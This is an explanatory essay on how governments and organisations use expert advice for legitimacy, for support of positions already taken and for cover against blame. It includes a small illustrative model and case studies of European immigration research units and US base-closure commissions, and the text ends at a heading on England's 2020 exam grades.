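# Expert advice sought for legitimacy and cover rather than for decisions

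## Why people ask for advice they may not use

Governments, companies and courts buy a great deal of expert advice from research units inside ministries, scientific committees, investment banks, management consultants and, increasingly, computer programs. The decision-maker (the official, board, judge or leader formally responsible for the choice) seeks advice on what to do or what is likely to happen. Since the late 1970s, researchers who study organisations and public policy have collected reasons to think that decision-makers do not ask only in order to choose better. Decision-makers also ask for advice to look competent, to strengthen a case they have already decided to make, or to share the blame if things turn out badly. Advice sought for these reasons costs money and can make a careless decision look careful.

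### Reports that nobody reads

In the textbook account of a decision, a person gathers information before choosing, weighs everything relevant, uses the information available before requesting more, and does not collect irrelevant information. Organisations often break all four rules. The influential paper *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) starts from this observation. It describes people in organisations who "ask for reports and do not read them", and who act first and receive the information they requested later.

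Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a 2012 blog post, goes through the paper's explanations one at a time. Two of them are innocent. People can absorb only so much information, so some of it goes unread, and some of it turns out to be irrelevant. Neither explains why managers keep asking for more, since a manager who already has too much to read ought to ask for less.

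Feldman and March therefore looked at who gains from gathering information. The people who collect it are often not the people who use it, and collectors may care more about volume than relevance. Organisations also gather information to monitor their work, as when a firm logs working hours or compares sales with targets, and most of those figures aren't needed until something goes wrong. People also use information to persuade. When rival factions each bend the facts towards the option they favour, each has a reason to present more facts than its opponents, but the growing stock of information becomes less useful because a sensible listener learns to trust none of it.

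Their remaining explanations apply more directly to advice. Decision-makers know that many of their choices will prove poor in hindsight, and that critics will then ask why they overlooked some piece of information. Gathering more information than they can use is a reasonable precaution against such criticism. Information also works as a symbol. In an organisation that values rational choice, people take a thick file as a sign that the person in charge decides things properly, and it reassures superiors whether or not anyone has opened it. This works even if no critic ever appears, and the decision-maker need not be cynical, since colleagues expect a competent person to ask for reports.

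Carol Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, raised a similar doubt from the researchers' side. Her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised on AcaWiki, identifies seven meanings of "using" social research in policymaking. The most hopeful are the knowledge-driven model, in which basic research leads to applied research, development and application, and the problem-solving model, in which officials who agree on a goal commission a study to find the means. Weiss thought the knowledge-driven sequence was rare in the social sciences. She called the usual expectation of commissioned research "wildly optimistic" because it required several conditions to coincide: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to take it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time, make sense to their readers and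 offend no strong political interest. She judged that most studies came and went without visibly affecting policy.

Weiss's political model describes officials who have already taken a position, out of interest or ideology, that research is unlikely to change. They use the findings as arguments. Weiss saw some value in this, because research is more likely to affect the outcome when it already has supporters. In what she called the tactical model, the findings hardly matter. An agency uses the existence of research to deflect criticism, allies itself with well-known researchers for prestige, or funds a large number of academics, who then defend it when Congress reviews its budget.

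Under the other meanings, use is harder to see. In the interactive model, researchers are one group among the journalists, planners, politicians and lobbyists who piece together a view of a problem. In the enlightenment model, which Weiss considered the main way social research influences policy, concepts gradually enter general discussion and change how people think about an issue without settling any particular decision. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* highlights the same idea in an article Weiss published in 1977, that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. Her seventh meaning treats social science as one intellectual pursuit among many, subject, like policy, to the fashions of the period. Anyone who looks only for changed decisions will therefore miss some real influence.

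### Three functions of knowledge

Weiss's list covers many kinds of use but is loosely organized, and Weiss does not explain when to expect each one. The political scientist Christina Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, reduced the list to three and set out the conditions under which to expect each. She took up the same puzzle as Feldman and March, but at the scale of a state. In the early 2000s the British civil service was spending around £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research, and the government talked constantly of "evidence-based" policy. Yet critics repeatedly found policy at odds with research, including research that ministries had commissioned or carried out themselves, and the ministries' own researchers complained that they had little say in decisions.

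When officials don't use the research they commission, people usually blame electoral pressure that makes the experts' answer politically impossible, officials' lack of time and training to absorb research, or researchers who write abstractly about the wrong things. Boswell grants that each account has some truth in it, but objects that none explains why officials keep commissioning research they ignore. Her objection is good but not quite conclusive. A department might commission ten studies in the hope that one will prove usable, much as a publisher buys ten novels hoping that one will sell. Unused reports alone therefore don't show that officials value research for something other than its content.

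Her own answer is that knowledge serves three functions:

- **Instrumental use**: the decision-maker uses advice to choose or adjust what is done.
- **Legitimating use** (Boswell writes "legitimizing"): the decision-maker uses advice to signal competence to make sound decisions, whatever the advice contains.
- **Substantiating use**: the decision-maker uses advice to lend authority to a position already held, and to weaken the positions of rivals.

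Symbolic use consists of legitimating use and substantiating use, which differ in whether the findings matter. In legitimating use, a ministry might set up a migration research unit so that other departments will take it seriously on migration. Having the unit is enough, and almost any findings will do. In substantiating use, a ministry might have already settled on a points system for visas and want research to support it. This ministry needs favorable findings, so it has a motive to steer its researchers that the first ministry lacks.

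An earlier article, *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008), set out when each use should prevail. Boswell borrowed from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson a contrast between action organisations, which the public judges by results, and political organisations, which it judges by what they say and decide. An action organisation that recognises a gap in its knowledge has reason to use research instrumentally, because knowing more should improve its results. A political organisation gains more from being seen to consult. An agency of either type will look harder for sources of legitimacy if it is unsure of its survival or budget. Substantiating use depends instead on the policy area. It should appear where people disagree about policy but accept evidence as a proper way to settle the disagreement. A favourable study helps little where everyone regards the dispute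 as one of values, to be resolved by counting votes. Boswell applied the scheme to the European Commission's work on immigration, which she chose because it seemed likely to show symbolic use.

Boswell also argued that symbolic use of expert knowledge can be either calculated or a habit that fits deep-seated ideas about how an office should behave. Even calculated use depends on other people's habits, because expert knowledge can lend weight to a policy only in a culture that already respects it. In her view, theories of pure self-interest take that respect for granted and cannot explain it.

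### Avoiding blame

Unlike these uses, cover matters only when something goes wrong. It is the reduction in blame or liability that a decision-maker enjoys after a failure because an adviser had endorsed the choice. The wish to shift blame is old. LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021) recounts that Machiavelli admired Cesare Borgia for delegating the blame for cruelty to his Spanish minister in 1502 and then holding the minister to account. A more recent example comes from the winter of 2014, when floods in Somerset became a political crisis. According to ConservativeHome's *Breaking up the Environment Agency just became politically desirable* (2014), Eric Pickles became the first member of the British government to blame the Environment Agency, the public body in charge of flood defences, when he apologised for having taken its advice. Nothing suggests that ministers had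 sought the advice for cover, but they could still use it to shift blame.

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that voters have a negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to losses, real or potential, than to gains. If voters feel a loss of £100 twice as keenly as a gain of £100, a minister who takes £100 from each member of one group and gives it to each member of another group of the same size becomes less popular, even though average wealth is unchanged. Politicians who understand this will put avoiding blame for unpopular actions ahead of winning credit for popular ones. Weaver listed ways they do so, including keeping awkward matters off the agenda, scapegoating, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. He also concluded that politicians will give up discretion even when keeping it would give them valuable chances to claim credit.

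Experimental evidence supports the negativity bias in Weaver's argument. Munis and Ashton found that people need less negative than positive information to judge a politician and are quicker to punish than to reward. Both tendencies are mostly stronger when the politician belongs to the other party. It is less clear how much this bias affects votes. Some research on welfare reform finds that governments gain about as much support from expanding benefits as they lose from cutting them. Weaver's argument holds even if the bias is weaker than he supposes, because politicians who believe in it will behave the same way.

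Blame avoidance means arranging policy, organisation or presentation so that blame for losses falls elsewhere. This wording follows a classification by the political scientist Christopher Hood, and *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) defines its parts. Presentational strategies use spin, excuses and justifications to influence what the public thinks. Policy strategies use rules and procedures that remove discretion or otherwise attract the least criticism. Agency strategies limit the officeholder's formal responsibility, chiefly by delegation. An official can make excuses at any time, but delegation and fixed procedures can deflect blame only if they are in place before the failure. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) build a model on much the same distinction, between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance.

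Commissioning advice does not fit neatly under any one of Hood's headings. The official has not formally delegated anything, because the adviser does not make the decision. A standing practice of following the adviser is close to a policy strategy, because it removes discretion. But officials typically use an endorsement presentationally, obtaining it in advance and citing it afterwards as a justification. This may appeal to them partly because they remain in charge while the plan is going well.

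All of these strategies can fail through blame reversion, in which blame returns to the person who tried to pass it on. Hood (2002), in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game*, gives the example of British fuel prices in autumn 2000. Oil producers had limited output and world prices were rising, yet 63 per cent of respondents in one poll blamed the government most. Voters also seem to have held politicians at least partly responsible for worries about the safety of drinking water after water in England and Wales was privatised in 1989. In the rail crisis of autumn 2000, by contrast, 80 per cent of respondents in a poll said that Railtrack, the private owner of the network, should take the blame. But Hood notes that 42 per cent also held the previous Conservative government greatly to blame, so Labour ministers may have escaped blame because the Conservatives had privatised the railways.

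An adviser's departure does not always protect the minister. In late September 2002, the chair of England's exams regulator lost the post over a dispute about the grading of school-leaving exams. Less than four weeks later the Education Secretary, Estelle Morris, resigned as well. Hood and colleagues, who studied this case and a similar one in Scotland, doubted that delegation protects ministers in parliamentary systems from blame for operational failures. Deflecting blame can even be the worse choice. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who claimed blame kept more support than those who deflected it.

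### A small model of cover

The following illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows what advice would be worth to a person if it supplied only cover. A decision-maker has settled on a plan and will follow it whatever the adviser says. The plan fails with probability *f*. If it fails after the adviser endorsed it, the decision-maker receives *s* units less blame than if she had asked nobody. If it fails after she overruled a recorded objection, she receives *r* units more. The adviser endorses the plan with probability *q*, and the fees, delay and trouble of asking amount to *c*.

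Cover has value only if the plan fails. In that event the decision-maker saves *s* with probability *q* and loses *r* with probability 1 − *q*, so the advice is worth buying when

*f* × [*q* × *s* − (1 − *q*) × *r*] > *c*.

Solving for *q* gives the rate of endorsement above which she should ask:

*q* > (*c*/*f* + *r*) / (*s* + *r*).

If *f* = 0.3, *s* = 40, *r* = 60 and *c* = 2, the right-hand side is (6.7 + 60)/100, or about 0.67, so the adviser must endorse at least two plans in three to be worth hiring. If objections stay secret, *r* is zero and the threshold drops to 6.7/40, or about one in six. Even an adviser who objects to five plans out of six is then just about worth consulting, because the decision-maker can hide the objections and show the occasional endorsement when she needs it.

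If the plan fails only one time in ten, the endorsement rate needed to make the advice worth its cost rises to four in five when objections go on record and one in two when they are kept secret. If the plan fails one time in twenty, no endorsement rate is high enough. A person who buys advice purely for cover should therefore buy it for her riskiest plans, but a sincere person would also most want help with those plans, so demand for advice on risky decisions doesn't by itself show which motive a person has.

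In the model so far, the adviser's verdict is unrelated to whether the plan fails. A competent adviser's verdict is related, which makes asking worse for a decision-maker who will not listen. Suppose the adviser still endorses two plans in three and 30 per cent of all plans still fail. Now, though, 20 per cent of endorsed plans fail, compared with 50 per cent of opposed ones. The expected saving is 2/3 × 0.2 × 40, or 5.3, and the expected penalty is 1/3 × 0.5 × 60, or 10. The decision-maker would do better not to ask even if the advice were free, because the adviser now objects more often to the plans that fail. Someone who will not listen should therefore prefer an unskilled adviser to a skilled one who endorses equally often, so long as the public cannot tell them apart.

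Once the buyer has paid the fee, the penalty *r* is the only term in the model that counts against her, and it applies only if someone can find the objection later. A recorded objection helps to establish who is responsible, and Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blaming is not all bad because it can do the same.

The model leaves out the value of advice in improving a decision, because it assumes the decision-maker won't use it that way. It also leaves out legitimacy, which advice can bring whether or not the plan fails. Real officials are seldom this stubborn, but the case is useful because all the value of advice in it comes from cover.

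### The adviser who always agrees

The formula implies that the best adviser is one who always endorses (*q* = 1). But an endorsement that was certain to come carries no information about the plan, and a public that knew this ought to give it no weight. The saving *s* should therefore shrink as *q* grows, and reach zero when the adviser never objects.

Changing the invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose *s* is 80 × (1 − *q*), so that it equals 40 for an adviser who endorses half the time and zero for one who always does. With objections on record at *r* = 60, buying the advice is never worthwhile, whatever the value of *q*, because an adviser who endorses often enough to make an objection unlikely does so too often to be believed. With objections kept secret, it is worthwhile for endorsement rates between roughly 9 and 91 per cent, so the buyer should avoid an adviser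 who always endorses. Even this range is too wide, since a public that knew the adviser's habits would also have doubts about a plan for which no endorsement appeared.

Hood saw the same tension in the British crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". The more narrowly politicians choose their experts from one school of thought, the more likely the experts are to agree, and politicians can more easily shift the blame for a misjudgement onto a unanimous panel. But a narrow panel also provokes experts from other schools to contest its conclusions, and politicians then end up sharing the blame with the panel.

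If audiences reasoned this well, the market for agreeable advice should be small. It may survive because audiences are inattentive. Few voters or shareholders know how often an adviser has said no, and if objections are secret, they can't find out. They see the endorsements and a respected name. On Feldman and March's account, they may not look even that closely, because the sheer volume of information makes a decision more credible.

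Another answer is that some rules reward decision-makers for following a procedure, even if nobody is fooled. An auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee may ask only whether the decision-maker took advice from a qualified source. Such a rule keeps *s* high however predictable the adviser is, and the advice keeps its value to the buyer even if the public thinks it worthless. Publishing an adviser's record of past verdicts would help tell the two answers apart, because it should destroy cover that depends on inattention but not cover that depends on a rule.

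### Telling symbolic from instrumental use

Asking officials about their motives reveals little. Boswell reports that policymakers typically say they value research because it fills gaps in knowledge and so improves policy, and they may well believe it. She proposed looking instead at what outsiders can observe: how closely research topics fit the organisation's goals, how much decision-makers take part in choosing topics and digesting results, and how keen they are for others to know that they consult researchers. Those indicators suit a standing research unit. For a single piece of advice, four questions serve a similar purpose.

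| What to look at | Instrumental use | Legitimating use | Substantiating use or cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the request come? | While options were still open | At no particular point in a decision | After the decision-maker had settled on a course |
| Who chose the adviser, and for what? | Anyone, for relevant skill | The decision-maker, for standing | The decision-maker, for likely agreement |
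| Does unwelcome advice come out? | No strong interest either way | Often, since openness adds to the signal | Only if someone else forces it out |
| Do plans change afterwards? | Sometimes, in the direction of the advice | Rarely | In wording more than in substance |

Each of these signs can mislead on its own. A late request may be a sincere last check before an irreversible step. If the law dictates who chooses the adviser or whether the advice is published, the decision-maker's conduct on that point is not evidence of motive. An official may also suppress a report to protect security or commercial confidentiality.

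Whether a plan changes after advice is the most telling evidence of why the advice was sought, but also the easiest to misuse. A plan that stays the same after the adviser approves it is consistent with every motive, so the informative cases are those in which the adviser objected. Even then, a decision-maker who kept the plan may have weighed the objection honestly and found it wrong. An adviser can also influence a plan before seeing it. A board that expects a hard question may drop the worst part of its plan before submitting it, and the record will then show an endorsement with no changes. In Weiss's enlightenment model, influence can also come years later, through a change in how officials understand the problem.

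A person can also have several motives for seeking advice, and they can change over time. A minister may order a study because her department does not know the answer, quote it in cabinet because it favours her, and be glad of the cover it gives her when the scheme fails three years later. Observers nearly always have to infer which of these purposes mattered from what the person did. The inference is safest when several signs point the same way, as when a decision-maker asked for advice late, picked the adviser herself, and went ahead with the plan despite an objection she tried to keep private.

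## Government research units on immigration

Between 2000 and 2005, three organisations responsible for immigration policy in Europe began producing their own research. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, launched a research service in 2000. The European Commission's directorate for justice and home affairs set up the European Migration Network in 2002, and the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, an agency of the interior ministry, opened a research group in January 2005. In each case the official reason was that better knowledge would lead to better policy. Boswell (2009) compared the three to find out whether officials wanted the research for that purpose.

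### What Boswell predicted

Boswell expected instrumental use where outsiders judge an organisation by its results, legitimating use where they judge it by its words and decisions, and substantiating use where people look to expertise to settle a policy dispute. In her scheme, an organisation's insecurity encourages all three uses, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

The Commission's directorate was the most likely to use research symbolically. Its commissioner answered to no electorate and had little part in carrying out policy, as Boswell (2009) explains in *The European Commission*. The directorate was also competing with other departments and national governments for control of immigration policy, and it held liberal views that it could defend with economic and legal arguments. The Home Office worked under performance targets and steady press attention, so in *The British Home Office*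 Boswell (2009) expected its officials to use research to improve results.

In *The German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees*, Boswell (2009) based the prediction for Germany on national tradition. German civil servants draw authority from rational procedure and expertise, so a German agency should value research for the standing it brings. This prediction is less securely tied to the general theory than the other two. The agency produces visible results by deciding asylum claims and running integration courses, and from that alone one might have expected it to use research instrumentally.

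Boswell looked for different outward signs of each use of research. She expected officials who wanted research for its content to follow the work closely and care little about publicity. Officials who wanted standing might leave the researchers alone but would advertise them widely, and those who wanted support for a position would publicise the results selectively.

### The European Migration Network

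To study the network, Boswell held nine interviews with Commission and national officials, collected questionnaires from ten of the directorate's staff, sat in on three meetings and read the documents. The directorate started with a very broad mandate to monitor the legal, demographic, economic, social and political aspects of migration and asylum, and it first wanted a network of independent, well-reputed researchers under a "scientific coordinator". Boswell takes both facts as signs that the directorate cared more about having a respectable network than about what the network would find.

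National interior ministries objected to losing control of such a sensitive subject, and most appointed government officials as their contact points. The Commission also lost faith in the original plan. One senior official told Boswell it was "utter nonsense" to expect research institutes to produce an objective view of migration, because one side or the other would use whatever they said.

The first large study, on the impact of immigration on Europe's societies, went badly. National reports varied in quality, and many were late. The Commission cancelled the launch planned for summer 2005 and published a heavily edited version the following March. Officials then chose narrower topics closer to upcoming decisions. But a study of asylum reception appeared only after the relevant directive was in force, and one on voluntary return was due months after national ministers had discussed the subject.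 The directorate timed other studies better, including one on highly skilled workers.

Few policy staff outside the small group that ran the network knew of its studies. The research they used came from outside institutes and conferences. The directorate sent glossy brochures to members of the European Parliament and others, and planned a conference to promote the network before negotiations over its legal basis in 2007. Boswell concludes that the network's main function was legitimation, although senior managers later saw that it could also help them argue for common policies.

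Her evidence is uneven. People starting something new would also be likely to write a vague mandate, and an official explained that nobody yet knew what the national contact points could do. The policy staff's ignorance of the studies is stronger evidence, particularly because they were looking for research elsewhere.

### The German Federal Office

Boswell (2015), in *Cultures of Knowledge Use in Policymaking*, describes the two national units in more detail. A new immigration law required the Federal Office to produce "analytical evidence" for managing migration but said little about what to study. The office's president, a politician by background, had fought to bring the researchers there. He wanted the office to become known as a "competence centre" and told the group that he hoped to see it on page three of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper.

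At first the researchers chose most of their own topics and took over projects from other bodies, such as a survey of selected immigrant groups that the interior and employment ministries had run together. They were social scientists in an organisation run by lawyers, and several described themselves to Boswell as outsiders. During 2005 the interior ministry realised they could be useful and began sending so many requests for briefings and answers to parliamentary questions that the group had to put its own projects aside.

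One of the ministry's early commissions shows how hard it was to turn research into support for a position. The government was dispersing ethnic German immigrants from central and eastern Europe around the country. Opponents had challenged this policy as an infringement of individual rights, and the ministry wanted material for its reply. The researchers spent a year and a half on surveys and delivered a 200-page report, though a much shorter paper would have served the ministry's purpose. Officials received the report politely, but it gave no direct answer on whether dispersal helped people integrate.

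Managers eventually chose to keep the group largely independent rather than have it serve other departments more closely, although many colleagues thought its research irrelevant. Boswell regards this as the clearest sign of legitimating use, because the office gave up practical value to keep academic credibility. But she also reports that independence helped to attract and retain researchers, which an office with instrumental aims would want too.

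Kratzer, in *Governmental Migration Research in Germany*, followed the office's output from 2005 to 2015 and found that the researchers gained some influence inside the bureaucracy. In return, they produced uncontroversial, depoliticised knowledge. Such knowledge suits an office that wants research mainly for its reputation, but the researchers' influence also means that the group became more useful in practice than it had been when Boswell did her interviews in 2008.

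### The Home Office

The British service began with twelve new research posts, part of a recruitment drive that brought in over 100 specialists across the Home Office, including prisons and policing. Barbara Roche, the immigration minister, presented the programme as a way to understand what drives migration and how to deal with it. Boswell thinks the breadth of the drive reflected the Blair government's enthusiasm for "evidence-based policy" more than any particular gap in officials' knowledge of immigration.

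The directorate that ran immigration paid half the bill and soon resented doing so. Its officials complained that the studies were abstract, slow and sometimes at odds with their own information. In 2004 managers moved the researchers into the directorate. Each project then needed a form stating its aims, timetable and purpose, followed by a review. Narrow evaluations and management information replaced broad studies. This was instrumental use of the kind Boswell had predicted, but it came only after four years and a reorganisation. By 2007 a government review of science in the Home Office had criticised the department for spending too much effort on immediate problems and too little on longer-term questions.

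The Labour government wanted to admit more foreign workers and used earlier research to argue for this. In speeches, press releases and parliamentary debates, it repeatedly cited a Home Office estimate that immigrants had made a net contribution of £2.5 billion to the public finances in 1999–2000.

The clearest example of advice sought for effect is a 2002 dispute within government over whether asylum seekers should be allowed to work. The Treasury and the Department for Work and Pensions were in favour. The Home Office objected that letting them work would attract people who came for economic reasons, and it cited research it had commissioned from the University of Swansea on how social networks spread information about countries of asylum. The findings did not directly support the objection. A former official told Boswell that one paragraph would say the Home Office had commissioned research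 on why asylum seekers come, and the next would say it was concerned about the right to work. Readers would assume that the research supported the concern.

### Where the predictions held

The Commission fits Boswell's predictions well, but she chose it because it was likely to fit them, and she calls her study of it only a "plausibility probe". The German office fits the prediction based on national tradition. In Britain, the predicted instrumental use came late, after a period when the service was used mainly to show commitment to evidence and to strengthen ministers' arguments.

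Boswell also found that British officials, though sceptical of research, quoted it often in political debate about immigration, while German officials respected research but made little reference to it in debate. If administrative culture determined how officials use research, the Germans should have relied on it more. She explains the difference by the nature of the two debates. The British argument over foreign workers centred on economic costs and benefits, on which experts could claim authority, while the German one centred on values and interests.

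This supports her prediction about substantiating use, but the argument is partly circular. Boswell herself says that the Labour government helped make the British debate an economic one. Ministers with favourable economic research have a reason to steer the debate towards economics, so their use of research may partly create the condition that is supposed to explain it.

### Reading motives from behaviour

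How the British case is classified depends heavily on the observer. *Researching the politics of knowledge in migration policy* (Natter 2024), a review of the field for a European research project, cites the Home Office's economic research as an example of instrumental use, while Boswell treats much the same research as substantiating. Each may be right about a different part of it. A Cabinet Office study begun in 1999 helped officials who favoured more labour migration to win the argument inside government, whereas the later £2.5 billion estimate served mostly to defend a policy that ministers had already adopted. Telling the two uses apart requires knowing when each person made up their mind, and interviews several years afterwards are a poor guide to that.

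The two symbolic uses are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In principle, only substantiating use needs helpful findings. Yet the Swansea research helped the Home Office's case even though its findings did not support it. Boswell also suspects the Commission of using studies on sensitive topics, such as migrant health workers, to "soften up" national governments, which would get used to cooperating on a subject by discussing research about it. She counts this as substantiating use, although almost any findings would serve the purpose.

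Three organisations are also too few to isolate the conditions in her theory. London and Brussels differ in many ways besides whether outsiders judge them by results. All three cases concern immigration, where conflicts over values are unusually strong. Boswell (2016), in *The ‘Epistemic Turn’ in Immigration Policy Analysis*, acknowledges that researchers had made almost no comparisons with other fields. She expects dependence on experts to be greater in health, energy or the environment.

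She also suggests that how governments use research depends on how often anyone measures a policy's results. Governments count asylum applications continuously, which gives officials a reason to use research to bring the numbers down, whereas the effects of integration policy may take years to appear and be impossible to trace to any one measure. This is plausible, but the Home Office's asylum staff, who had some of the tightest targets, wanted little research beyond what would help them meet those targets.

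The evidence also does not establish that symbolic use worked. Boswell shows what officials hoped to gain from research, but not whether other departments, governments or voters thought better of them for having it. An organisation's own staff are badly placed to judge that.

### Evidence from other countries

Studies of other countries suggest that governments do not always use expert advice on immigration symbolically. Boswell's review describes how the Dutch government adopted the conclusions of a 1979 advisory report on minorities almost word for word. Natter adds that the Netherlands' independent Scientific Council for Government Policy guided integration policy from the mid-1970s until a 2007 report on Dutch identity drew the council into political controversy.

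Boswell also summarises a project on immigrant integration in seven European countries. The researchers found more legitimating and substantiating use of expertise in every country after the issue became politically contentious. Seven countries are a broader base than three organisations, but the researchers drew partly on Boswell's categories, so their results share some of the difficulty of telling one use from another.

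More recent work on the European Union distinguishes research that officials never read from research they reject. Natter describes a 2023 study by Alagna, which examined evidence from Italian practitioners that measures against people-smuggling were backfiring. The evidence reached the European Parliament and its research service through a national prosecutor's office, but the Parliament voted down a motion to reform search and rescue at sea, partly to protect its position in dealings with the Commission and national governments. Better communication would not have changed this outcome. In another 2023 study that Natter discusses, Welfens and Bonjour concluded that the system for monitoring the EU's Trust Fund for Africa served mainly to justify particular organisations and policy choices, and much less to measure its projects' results.

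### Influence that takes years

The main rival to Boswell's account is Weiss's idea that research influences officials slowly, by changing how they see a problem. If Weiss is right, an unused report may matter long after the people who commissioned it have left. Boswell interviewed officials between 2006 and 2008, only a few years after the units opened, which was too early to see this kind of influence.

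She did find some sign that research had influenced officials. A 2002 Home Office study of why asylum seekers choose one country over another contradicted the common belief among operational staff that asylum law had a major effect on the choice. The study was unpopular in the directorate, but one official who advised on asylum policy told her that it had affected his thinking. He could not swear that he and his colleagues had ever referred to it directly, but "it was there as part of the background". A search for citations in policy papers would have missed this influence, although the evidence for it is one person's recollection about five years later.

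Natter's example covers a longer period. German governments long maintained, against overwhelming evidence, that Germany was not a country of immigration, until a new coalition of Social Democrats and Greens officially accepted in 1998 that it was. Research may have prepared the change, but an election had also brought different parties to power. Boswell's *Can debates on immigration be ‘evidence-based’?* offers a somewhat stronger case. After opponents blocked Chancellor Schröder's plans to admit more foreign workers in the early 2000s, he appointed a cross-party commission, which heard experts and other witnesses. Boswell credits the debate that followed with preparing Germany for gradual liberalisation from the late 2000s. But unions, employers and religious groups also sat on the commission, so bargaining among them may have mattered as much as the evidence.

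In Britain the influence of research faded. After the European Union expanded in 2004 and immigration rose, each side of the debate picked the studies that suited it, and the public came to see research as partisan and remote from ordinary concerns. By 2010 the Conservatives had adopted a single net migration target that covered all types of migrant alike. The research of the early 2000s may have changed how British politicians understood immigration, but any change did not last long.

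Slow influence is difficult to test, because an advocate can credit almost any later change to some earlier study. Natter proposes to start from what policymakers now assume about migrants and trace where they got those beliefs. That could show whether research had an effect, but not why anyone commissioned it. For example, the Home Office official's thinking changed, even though the department, according to Boswell, had hired its researchers partly because evidence was in fashion.

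## Independent bodies that take unpopular decisions: US base closures and England's 2020 exam grades

The immigration units had no power over policy, so officials could ignore what they wrote. Elected officials sometimes go further and hand part of the decision to an arm's-length body, a public organisation that takes or prepares decisions outside a minister's direct control. This ought to protect them better than advice does, since a minister who did not make a decision has less to answer for. The body's judgement then also affects what happens.

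### Why elected officials give up control

A legislature that wants to regulate an industry can write detailed rules for the courts to enforce, or it can create an agency to write them. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) surveyed the reasons American legislators might have for choosing an agency. They may think agencies are inherently better at the job, hold an ideology that favours administrators, or be unsure how regulation will work in future. They may also want to avoid the political and other drawbacks of regulating directly. Fiorina drew no firm conclusions, but he thought that citing the complexity of modern problems and the demands on legislators' time was largely rationalisation, since politicians find time for complicated subjects when they have a reason to.

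The argument about escaping costs works roughly as follows. A legislator votes for clean air and leaves an agency to decide which factories must pay for it. She takes credit for the law, and when a factory in her district complains, she complains about the agency too. The price is that she may lose some of the credit as well. Suppose that writing the rules herself would earn her credit *b* and blame *c*, and that after delegating she keeps a share *β* of the credit and a share *γ* of the blame. She gains by delegating when

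(1 − *γ*) × *c* > (1 − *β*) × *b*,

that is, when the blame she escapes exceeds the credit she gives up. With *b* = 10, *c* = 8 and half the credit kept, delegation pays if she keeps a quarter of the blame but not if she keeps three quarters. The argument therefore depends on how much blame really moves to the agency.

The two main rivals to blame avoidance as an explanation for delegation are expertise and credible commitment. Few legislators can judge the safety of a drug or a reactor, so they appoint people who can. In credible commitment, an official gives up a decision because she would later be tempted to break her promise, and she may do so without expecting any relief from blame. For example, a government facing an election has a reason to cut interest rates, so investors are more likely to believe its promise of low inflation if an independent central bank sets rates.

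Officials who delegate to gain expertise can be expected to hand over technical decisions whether or not they are popular. Those who want to commit themselves to a policy can be expected to make the arrangement hard to undo. Those who mainly want to escape blame can be expected to hand over decisions that impose losses, keep those that bring gains, and be quick to criticise the body they created. One arrangement can serve more than one of these purposes, as the American base closures did.

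### A list that Congress could not amend

A military base brings jobs to one district, while taxpayers everywhere share the savings from closing it. In the 1980s, Congress's procedural requirements for closures were so demanding that no major base closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. Defence budgets had meanwhile fallen for three years in a row. *Previous Base Closure Rounds* (1995) recounts that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci chartered a commission in May 1988 to find obsolete bases. That October, Congress put the process into law, with an expedited review and a partial exemption from environmental rules.

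Congress revised the procedure for later rounds, which went broadly as follows:

1. Congress passes a temporary law authorising a round of closures.
2. The Pentagon judges its bases against uniform criteria and proposes a list. Congress's audit office reviews the data.
3. An independent commission holds public hearings, visits bases and draws up its own version of the list.
4. The president decides whether to approve the commission's list.
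5. Congress can reject the whole list but cannot amend it. If it does not reject the list, the closures go ahead.

In April 1991, the Pentagon nominated 43 installations for closure and 29 for "realignment", which means moving or shrinking their work. The commission then spent two and a half months reviewing the list and held 15 hearings in Washington and 14 elsewhere.

The rule against amendments matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing any one base gives each of the 435 congressional districts 0.1 units, but the base's own district loses 20. The closure is worthwhile because the total gain of 43.5 exceeds the loss. In a separate vote, though, one member fights hard and the other 434 have almost nothing at stake, so they may well save the base in return for a favour. Now put 30 such closures on a single list that cannot be amended. Each of the 405 unaffected districts gains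 3 units, which is worth defending, and the 30 members who lose a base do not have the votes to stop it.

The first four rounds, between 1988 and 1995, recommended 97 major bases for closure or realignment. Another report, also titled *Military Base Closures*, records that the Pentagon finished work on all 451 installations involved, large and small, on schedule by the end of the 2001 fiscal year. Congress's auditors estimated net savings of about $16.7 billion by then and about $6.6 billion a year afterward. A fifth round followed in 2005, and the special authority lapsed in April 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*.

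The need for expertise explains little of this arrangement, because the Pentagon already knew its bases and wrote the first list. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the stated purpose was to insulate closures from favouritism and other political interference. Members of Congress committed themselves in advance not to interfere because they knew that they otherwise would, largely because each feared being blamed for a closure at home. Under the new procedure, a member could defend the local base at a hearing and vote against the list, and the closures could still go ahead.

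This cover depended on Congress following the commission's recommendations. If members could have removed individual bases from the list, voters could have asked each member why their local base was still on it. Officials can ignore an adviser they use only symbolically, but this commission had influence because members wanted to avoid blame.

The procedure was probably not the only reason the bases closed. The armed forces shrank sharply after the Cold War, and the pressure to close bases would have grown under any rules. The closures show that enough members of Congress were willing to risk angering voters, but not whether voters punished them for it.

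### How a formula set A-level grades

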